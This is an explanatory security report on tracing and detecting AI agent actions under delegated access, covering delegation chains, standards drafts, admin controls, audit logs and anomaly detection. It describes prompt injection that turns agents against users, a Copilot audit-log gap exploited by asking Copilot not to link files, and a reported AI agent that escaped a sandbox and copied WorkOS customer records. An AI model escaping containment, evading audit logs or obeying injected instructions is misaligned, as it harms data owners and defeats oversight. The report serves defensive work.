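The gateway cannot record calls that bypass it. Ruth's agent may bypass it by using a browser or a key that she pasted into a script. The Drift thief queried Salesforce directly with stolen tokens, so a gateway at Drift would have recorded none of those queries. Mishra and Sharad suggest treating missing records as a clue, for instance when an agent has access to a tool but the gateway has no record of its use. This seems weak, since an agent often has no reason to use a tool. Checking Salesforce's log against the gateway's is more promising. If Salesforce's log contained requests made with Drift's tokens and the gateway had no matching records, somebody else was probably using the tokens.

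The gateway does not determine intent either. If Ruth's agent leaks data by following an instruction that a stranger hid in an email, the gateway records the agent's actions under Ruth's delegation. The record correctly shows whose authority the agent used, but it could unfairly make Ruth look responsible for the leak.

An employee who wants to avoid notice could also split the work across several delegations. Mishra and Sharad describe someone who creates ten delegations that each read one sensitive document, and an eleventh that shares the results outside the company. No single delegation looks alarming, but all eleven lead back to the same person, so an investigator can still search by that person's name.

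If agents could supply any identifier, a compromised agent could attribute its actions to somebody else's job. The gateway therefore creates or checks the identifiers itself and ties each one to an authenticated person. This protects Ruth from a colleague's agent, but it may not keep her own two jobs apart. If her agent works on the quotation and the delivery report together and attaches the wrong identifier to a call, checking Ruth's identity will not reveal the mistake, because both jobs belong to her.

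### Chains of agents

Attribution gets harder when agents give work to other agents. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain from a person to the organisation that deploys the agent, then to a main agent, helper agents and finally the tool that carries out the action. Planning steps, retrieved documents and model-written text may come between the original request and that action.

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant why a customer is unhappy. The assistant passes the question to a research agent. The research agent calls a connector run by a small software firm, and the connector queries the customer database. RFC 8693 can represent this by placing one `act` claim inside another:

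```
{
  "sub": "ruth@example.com",
  "aud": "https://customers.example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "connector",
    "act": {
      "sub": "research-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the innermost is the earliest. The standard requires the database to ignore the earlier actors when it decides whether to allow the request. So even if Ruth's employer distrusts the research agent, the database can't use that agent's involvement as a reason to refuse the query. The history is meant for investigators, who can use it only if the database logs it.

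The history survives only if, at each step, the caller exchanges its token for a new one and an authorisation server adds the new actor. If the connector uses its own API key for the database, the database's log contains only that key, not Ruth, her assistant or the research agent. An investigator then has to ask the software firm for its own log and match the two by time. This gap may be common, since many of the MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues tested connected onward to another service.

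A chain that crosses company boundaries also involves several authorisation servers, and each must trust what the others wrote. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, observes that existing methods assume a single trust domain (systems under common control) and only a few handovers.

Delegation chains can branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues note. Branches are manageable because each helper agent can have its own token with its own history. But if two research agents send their findings to a third, which then updates the customer's record, a nested `act` claim can contain only one of the two routes. Mishra and Sharad's identifiers have the same limit because each delegation record can hold only one parent.

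### How many companies can trace agent actions

The nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025, and 28% said they could reliably trace agent actions to a human or system in all their environments. This is the most widely quoted figure on the subject. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

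Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) describes the same 28% as able to trace actions to a "human sponsor". This is a stricter test than the Alliance's wording, which would also cover a company that traced an action to a scheduled program, so the share that can always find the responsible person may be below 28%.

About three-quarters of respondents could trace at least some of their agents' actions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Of all respondents, 28% could trace actions in every environment and 46% in some, while 9% could not trace them at all and 16% were unsure. In the same survey, 45% said they had end-to-end session tracing, more than the 28% who could trace actions everywhere. This gap is consistent with Mishra and Sharad's argument that traces alone do not establish who authorised an action, but some companies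 may simply have tracing in only part of their systems. Only 21% kept a real-time inventory of their agents, which left many without a current list to start from.

A second survey by the Alliance, commissioned by the access-management company Aembit, suggests why attribution fails. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that 43% of organisations used shared or generic service accounts for agents, which hides which agent acted. It also reports that 31% said agents sometimes operated under a human user's identity, which makes an agent's actions look like that person's.

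The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) is named after another Aembit survey result, which put the figure at 68%. Security Point Break describes these organisations as unable to tell the two apart "very clearly". If the survey used that wording, the 68% may include people who could tell them apart fairly well. Both surveys also rely on what staff believe about their own systems, and few of those staff may ever have had to trace an agent's action in a real investigation.

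### Standards in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) received several overlapping proposals for agents in 2025 and 2026. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless its authors revise it or a working group adopts it.

In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025) proposed a `requested_actor` parameter that an application would use to specify the agent when asking for a user's authorisation. Ruth could then approve one particular agent, not just the vendor's application. The draft expired in February 2026. Two months later, McGuinness (2026) pointed out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards don't define a consistent way to use the `act` claim across token types. Without one, two services could both support the claim and still be unable to interpret each other's tokens.

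In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) write that existing audit systems often capture isolated events without consistently representing delegation or the user's intent. They propose linking that intent to the delegation, the authorisation and the resulting action. This would address the same gap as Mishra and Sharad's gateway and go further by including intent. Xue's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation over several steps.

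The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has made the most progress. Its authors include employees of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, and it mainly explains how to combine existing standards. It would require companies to keep tamper-evident logs. Each entry would have to contain at least:

- the agent's authenticated identifier, and the user or system it acted for
- the resource or tool, the requested action and whether the system allowed it
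- the time, and an identifier that links related requests
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and the reason for it

The linking identifier could tie an action to an instruction, but only if the company creates a new one for each instruction and every service passes it on. The draft supports this within a single service through transaction tokens, which are short-lived and carry a unique identifier for one transaction. For longer chains, it says only that operators should be able to reconstruct a task from start to finish.

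Reviewers in the IETF group that works on identities for software noticed this weakness in June 2026. According to the group's minutes (IETF, 2026), one participant said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards", and another asked the group to make sure it covered chains of agents. The group adopted it anyway, and by September Kasselman and colleagues had a successor under a new name. The successor carries more weight than a draft from individuals, but it is still unfinished.

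The OAuth group was less settled. Its minutes from the same month (IETF, 2026) include a question about whether it was "way too early" for some of this work. Participants also discussed separating the identifier for a type of agent from the identifier for one running copy. Separate identifiers would help a company find out which run of the sales assistant opened the 900 messages, since today every run may share one client identifier.

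In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out a possible project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST would build a demonstration in its laboratories with products already on the market, then publish a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), which announces a conference talk on 10 November about the feedback and next steps. NIST has released a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

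Companies can already use some of this. Kasselman and colleagues build on SPIFFE, a widely deployed system that gives each running program a unique identifier and short-lived credentials to prove it. With Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which Okta and Anthropic already support, the employer's identity provider should have a record of which AI product obtained access for whom, which is enough to find the right connection and cut it off. But the identity provider isn't involved in later requests, so it cannot record which of Ruth's instructions led the agent to open a particular file. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep them within what that person had delegated and let the person contest them afterwards.

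## Detecting misuse of authorised access

Ruth's employer can investigate the 900 messages that her account opened at 3 am only if somebody notices them. Its security team first has to know that the agent has delegated access. The mail service has to log the agent's requests and keep the log long enough. The team then has to distinguish misuse from the agent's normal work, which is usually the hardest part.

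### How employees connect their own agents

Employees connect personal agents to work accounts much as they connect other apps, often without telling the IT department. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes the main routes, and each leaves traces in a different place:

| How the employee connects the agent | Where the employer might find it |
|---|---|
| OAuth consent | The list of connected apps at Google or Microsoft |
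| A password saved in the agent's own browser | Login records, under the employee's name |
| An API key or personal access token | The service's list of keys, if it has one |
| An agent installed on the employee's laptop | Software that monitors the laptop |

An agent is probably hardest to spot when it logs in with Ruth's password, because the work application records an ordinary login by Ruth. The only clue may be an internet address that belongs to the agent's vendor.

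An agent on a laptop can read work files without contacting an online service. Meta released a Mac app for its Muse agent on 18 September 2026. With the user's permission, the app can read files, notes, calendars and email, and the user can give it access to the whole disk. If it reads work files already on the laptop, Google and Microsoft receive no request to log.

### What administrators can list, block and revoke

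For agents that use OAuth, Google gives administrators a fairly complete list. According to Google, its console shows the outside apps that have accessed company data, how many people use each one and which scopes it requests. An app typically appears 24 to 48 hours after a user approves it, so an agent could copy a whole mailbox first. The administrator can give each app one of four settings:

- **Trusted:** the app can use any Google Workspace service.
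- **Specific Google data:** it can request only the scopes that the administrator selects.
- **Limited:** it can use only services that the administrator has left unrestricted.
- **Blocked:** it can't use any Google data.

If an administrator restricts a service such as Gmail, existing apps not marked as trusted stop working and Google revokes their tokens. For mail, files and chat, the administrator can restrict only the scopes that Google considers high-risk, which include all three that Ruth's assistant requested for her mail and files. These restrictions are optional, and by default employees can connect any outside app.

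Microsoft's Entra admin centre also lists permissions granted by both administrators and individual users. Microsoft's *Review permissions granted to enterprise applications* explains that an administrator can revoke administrator grants there with a few clicks, but needs a script or a direct API call to revoke user grants. Ruth could approve the same app again after her grant is revoked, unless the administrator also blocks her from doing so.

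Microsoft's defaults have become much stricter than Google's. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* reports that Microsoft made the first change in mid-August 2025, when it stopped letting users approve four permissions that cover all their files and sites. By late November, it had also blocked users from approving 20 permissions for Outlook and Teams. Microsoft (2026) announced that the policy would cover more permissions for Exchange, its mail service, from June 2026. Users now have to ask an administrator to approve most apps that request these permissions.

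The June change leaves existing approvals in place and does not affect companies that wrote their own consent policies. An agent that Ruth connected in 2024 could therefore still have access that she could not grant today, and somebody has to find and remove it.

### Do AI connectors escape these controls?

Material Security, which sells software for monitoring OAuth grants, argues in an article for The Hacker News that employees' AI tools receive tokens with "no centralized visibility". Official documentation contradicts this for ordinary OAuth connectors. Anthropic tells Google administrators how to find Claude among the third-party apps and mark it as trusted. OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* explains that a Google administrator controls whether ChatGPT may use the scopes it needs, and that the user gets an error if the administrator blocks one.

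On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to turn on the Google connectors before anyone can use them. Personal plans have the same connectors but no company owner. If Ruth connects a personal Claude account to her work mailbox, her employer's Claude administrator has no control over the connection and may never know about it. Her employer's Google administrator can still find the connection and block it, because the grant belongs to her work Google account.

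However, Google's setting applies to the application. An administrator who trusts Claude so that staff can use the company's plan probably also allows them to connect personal Claude accounts. The app list would show Claude in both cases, so it may not reveal that some company mail is going to an account with different storage and training terms.

The one acknowledged gap in Google's list is that it doesn't show the scopes of Google's own apps. Otherwise, the agents it misses are those that use saved passwords, API keys for other services or files on a laptop.

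A list is also useful only if somebody reads it. In a survey by Material Security, 80% of security leaders rated unmanaged OAuth grants a critical or significant risk, yet 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor them at scale, and another 33% relied on manual methods such as spreadsheets. Material Security benefits from this result, and its article doesn't give the sample size. But the figures fit the default settings, which let grants build up without requiring anyone to review them.

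### What the logs record

An app list shows what an agent could do. To find out what it did, the security team needs a log of its requests, and both the detail and the price vary:

| Log | What it records | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Google: approvals | The user, the app, its scopes and when the user granted or withdrew access | Workspace customers |
| Google: API calls | The app, the type of request and the size of the reply | Enterprise Standard and Plus, Education Standard and Plus, Cloud Identity Premium |
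| Microsoft: Copilot | The user, the agent and the files or messages it opened | Any company that has turned on auditing |
| Microsoft: other companies' AI apps | What users and administrators did with the app | Companies that pay for each record |

Google's *OAuth log events* sets out the plan limits in the second row. A company on a Google Business plan could learn from the OAuth log that Ruth approved the assistant in March, but not that the assistant made 900 requests last night. Google's separate logs for Gmail and Drive may show some of this missing activity.

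Even on the expensive plans, an API-call record can show that the assistant fetched messages and how many bytes it received, but the listed fields don't identify the messages. Google has added fields for the name of an AI agent and for whether a user approved its action. So far the agent details cover only Workspace Studio, Google's tool for automating work, though Google plans to add other agents.

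Microsoft records more detail about Copilot. Each log entry can list every file or email that Copilot opened, the file's confidentiality label and whether Microsoft's software detected injected instructions in it. The software can miss such instructions. Those in EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter, so the log could show no detection for a similar attack.

### Delays and retention

Google's OAuth log can lag by up to a few hours, whereas its Gmail and Drive logs usually take a couple of minutes. An access token that lasts an hour may therefore expire before its use appears in the OAuth log. Google's *Data retention and lag times* adds that, in rare cases, an event may never appear.

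Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) states that Google keeps OAuth logs for six months by default on many plans. Google's documentation also gives six months, lists no longer period for any plan and says that administrators can't change it. According to Google, a company can keep the records for longer by sharing them with Google Cloud, where it can also analyse them. The company has to opt in to sharing, so it should do this before an incident.

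The log keeps records for six months, which is short compared with the life of a grant. Suppose Ruth approves the assistant on 1 March, a thief starts using a copied token in April and her employer notices on 1 December. The assistant still appears in the list of apps, but the log goes back only to about 1 June, so the records of Ruth's approval and the thief's activity in April and May have gone.

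The Vercel breach lasted about two months, so its early records should have survived. If Trend Micro's original estimate of 22 months had been right, the log would no longer have covered the first 16 months.

Other services have similar limits. TurnGate, a vendor that compares them, lists 180 days for GitHub's enterprise logs and a year for most HubSpot logs, though some HubSpot reports go back only 90 days. Microsoft keeps its pay-as-you-go records of other companies' AI apps for 180 days.

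### The gap in Copilot's audit log

A log can also appear complete while omitting events. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log listing it. He found he could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. An employee planning to join a competitor could have used the same request to read confidential documents without leaving a record of which ones.

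It could also happen by accident. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that Korman found the log unreliable while testing a product that relied on it. He later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the problem about a year earlier.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but did not enter it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because customers had nothing to install. It also told Korman that it had no plans to tell customers about the flaw. Customers still needed to know about the missing records, even though the repair required nothing from them, because they may otherwise treat an old log as proof that nobody opened a file.

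Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an independent test of the repair. The tester asked Copilot to find a document about the fault and summarise it without a link or reference, and this time the audit record listed the files Copilot had consulted. This was a single test, but it repeated the kind of request that had caused the problem. The repair could not restore the missing entries, so logs from before 18 August 2025 remain an unreliable record of which files Copilot consulted.

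Complete records also carry a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that the other side in a lawsuit could demand every file that Copilot opened while answering a question, even those it opened only briefly.

### Why web and prompt filters miss these transfers

Many companies have data loss prevention (DLP) software, which checks what employees send to websites and chatbots. It usually runs in the browser or on the company's network. It could catch Ruth pasting a contract into a chatbot, but it would miss most of what her sales assistant does:

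1. Ruth approves the assistant in her browser. DLP software could record her visit to the consent page.
2. The AI vendor's server exchanges the authorisation code for tokens. This exchange doesn't pass through Ruth's laptop.
3. At 3 am, the vendor's server sends Google a token, and Google returns 900 messages. The data travels from one cloud service to another, without touching the employer's network.
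4. The vendor's server sends the text of the messages to a language model, perhaps at a third company. The employer's software can't inspect this transfer either.

Microsoft's pay-as-you-go log has the same limit for AI apps that a company hasn't deployed itself, because its data on them comes from DLP software in the browser or on the network.

A tool that inspects prompts may also have no new prompt to inspect. For example, OpenAI lets eligible users create a task that runs whenever a matching email arrives in Gmail. The user writes the instruction once, and it may contain nothing confidential. After that, each run starts when an email arrives from somebody else.

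Agents on a laptop, by contrast, send their traffic from the company's own device, where monitoring software could catch it, but they may never appear in Google's list of apps. A company that monitors only its devices or only that list may therefore miss one of these groups of agents. A gateway like Mishra and Sharad's could record the agents that a company runs itself, but employees have no reason to connect their personal agents to it.

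### Why agents weaken baselines

If the security team has a complete log, anomaly detection software can compare each day's activity with a baseline, a record of what is normal for that user or app. This works best when normal activity is regular. For example, a backup program that always copies new files at midnight would stand out if it started reading old email at noon.

An agent's activity depends on what people ask it to do and on what arrives in the mailbox. Ruth's assistant might read 15 messages before one meeting and 600 before the next. An invented example shows how much room this gives a thief who uses the same grant. The alarm goes off when the number of messages read in a night exceeds the average by three standard deviations (a measure of how much the number varies from night to night):

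| | Backup program | Sales assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average messages read in a night | 200 | 200 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 150 |
| Alarm goes off above | 230 | 650 |
| Extra messages a thief can read on an average night | 30 | 450 |
| Time to copy 40,000 messages at that rate | More than three and a half years | 89 nights |

The assistant does no more work than the backup program on average, but its workload varies more, so the thief can copy the mailbox 15 times as fast. The thief might still set off the alarm on a night when the assistant is busy. A company could lower the threshold, but the assistant's own busy nights would then cause more false alarms.

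The type of activity doesn't help much in detecting misuse either. In Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), Rajan Kapoor of Material Security describes a thief using an OAuth grant to read mail and files and then moving on to other systems. He points out that agents increasingly do the same thing every day, by design. The article is sponsored, but the observation seems right. A burst of reading at 3 am followed by a query to the customer database would look alarming from a person, but Ruth's assistant does roughly this when it prepares for a meeting.

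An agent following a stranger's hidden instructions is even harder to detect than a thief with a copied token, whose address or software may be unfamiliar. The agent uses its usual software, address and token, so only its choice of data or recipient is unusual.

Attackers may also become harder to recognise as they adopt AI. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, suspected that AI had significantly sped up the attack on the company. Trend Micro warns that alarms set for the pace of human attackers may miss faster ones. It considers this a risk even if Rauch is wrong, because Microsoft reported in April 2026 that other attackers were already using generative AI to write code and automate their work. However, an intruder who copies everything in ten minutes produces a larger spike in activity than one who takes a month, although the security team has less time to react.

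### False alarms when misuse is rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and one of them is malicious. Suppose also that the detector catches 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would then raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most one correct alarm.

On an average day, the detector raises 0.95 true alerts (95% of 1) and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,999). That is roughly 105 false alerts for each true one. The chance that any given alert is real is:

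0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the company needs about 25 hours of work a day, or more than three full-time analysts. Because 99 out of 100 alerts are harmless, the analysts may stop looking carefully, much as users stop reading consent screens.

Catching more of the malicious sessions barely helps. With a detection rate of 100%, the chance that an alert is real rises only to 1%. Reducing false alarms matters far more:

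| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | False alerts for each true one | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 105 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 11 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 49% |

One malicious session a day is also a lot for most companies. With one malicious session a month, the detector in the first row would raise about 3,200 false alerts for each true alert.

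A company could require two signs of misuse before it raises an alert, such as an unusual volume and an unfamiliar address. If each sign appeared in 1% of harmless sessions, and the two were independent, only 0.01% would show both. The detector would still catch about 90% of malicious sessions if each sign appeared in 95% of them. But the signs may not be independent, because harmless changes in an agent's behaviour often happen together. When Ruth gives her assistant a new type of job, it may read more messages, open different files and work at a different hour, all on the same night.

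These calculations need a detector's real error rates. Material Security says its product weighs the reputation of the app's vendor, the app's actual API calls and the amount of data the user's account can reach, and can revoke a token automatically if the risk seems high. These are sensible things to measure, but the company's article gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. Buyers could estimate both by running the product on a month of their own logs with simulated thefts added.

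### What gave real intruders away

Real intruders have often been much less careful than the thief in the mailbox example. The thief who used Drift's tokens deleted the query jobs in Salesforce, but this did not affect the logs, according to Larsen and colleagues. The thief's software also connected to Salesforce under names such as `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0` and `python-requests/2.32.4`. Of the 20 internet addresses that Larsen and colleagues published, 18 belonged to the Tor network.

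A company does not need a baseline of normal behaviour to recognise a connection through Tor as suspicious, because a chat agent's server has no obvious reason to use it. The company could block such connections or limit the token to the vendor's own addresses. A fixed rule like this would probably cause very few false alarms, which makes it much more useful than a general search for odd behaviour. However, an intruder working inside Drift's own systems would have had the right address, and any thief can copy the name of the genuine software.

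The Drift logs are also more useful for investigating the theft than for detecting it early. Larsen and colleagues published the names and addresses on 26 August 2025, eight days after the last known queries. Customers who wanted the thief's exact queries had to open a support case with Salesforce.

In the Vercel case, one warning may have come from outside the company. Trend Micro cites a Vercel customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, who said OpenAI told him on 10 April 2026 that one of his API keys had leaked. He said the key had existed only in Vercel, which disclosed the breach nine days later. This is one customer's account, and it doesn't prove that Vercel knew of the breach by 10 April. But a leaked key found in public is a far more reliable sign of a breach than an unusual number of requests, so companies should treat such notices as urgent.

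An intrusion at the software company WorkOS in October 2026 shows how visible bulk copying can be. The intruder was an AI agent that, by its operator's account, had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. It found an internal sales tool on the open internet and got in with a predictable credential meant for software development. Because nobody had granted the agent access, the case is evidence about detection, not about the risks of delegated access.

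WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to 25 October and the bulk copying to 30 October. That day, before any automated alarm had detected the intruder, an employee noticed an unusually high number of queries to the customer database, and the company traced them to the tool. By then the copying had finished, and the intruder had gone unnoticed for five days.

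The surge may have stood out because the tool normally served a sales team with fairly regular habits. If the company's own agents had been querying the same database in bursts, the employee might have assumed that one of them was busy. WorkOS is now adding alerts for unusual access patterns and names the lack of a rate limit as one of the causes, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026). An hourly request limit would have slowed the copying on 30 October even if nobody had recognised the intruder, giving the employee time to notice before most of the records were copied.
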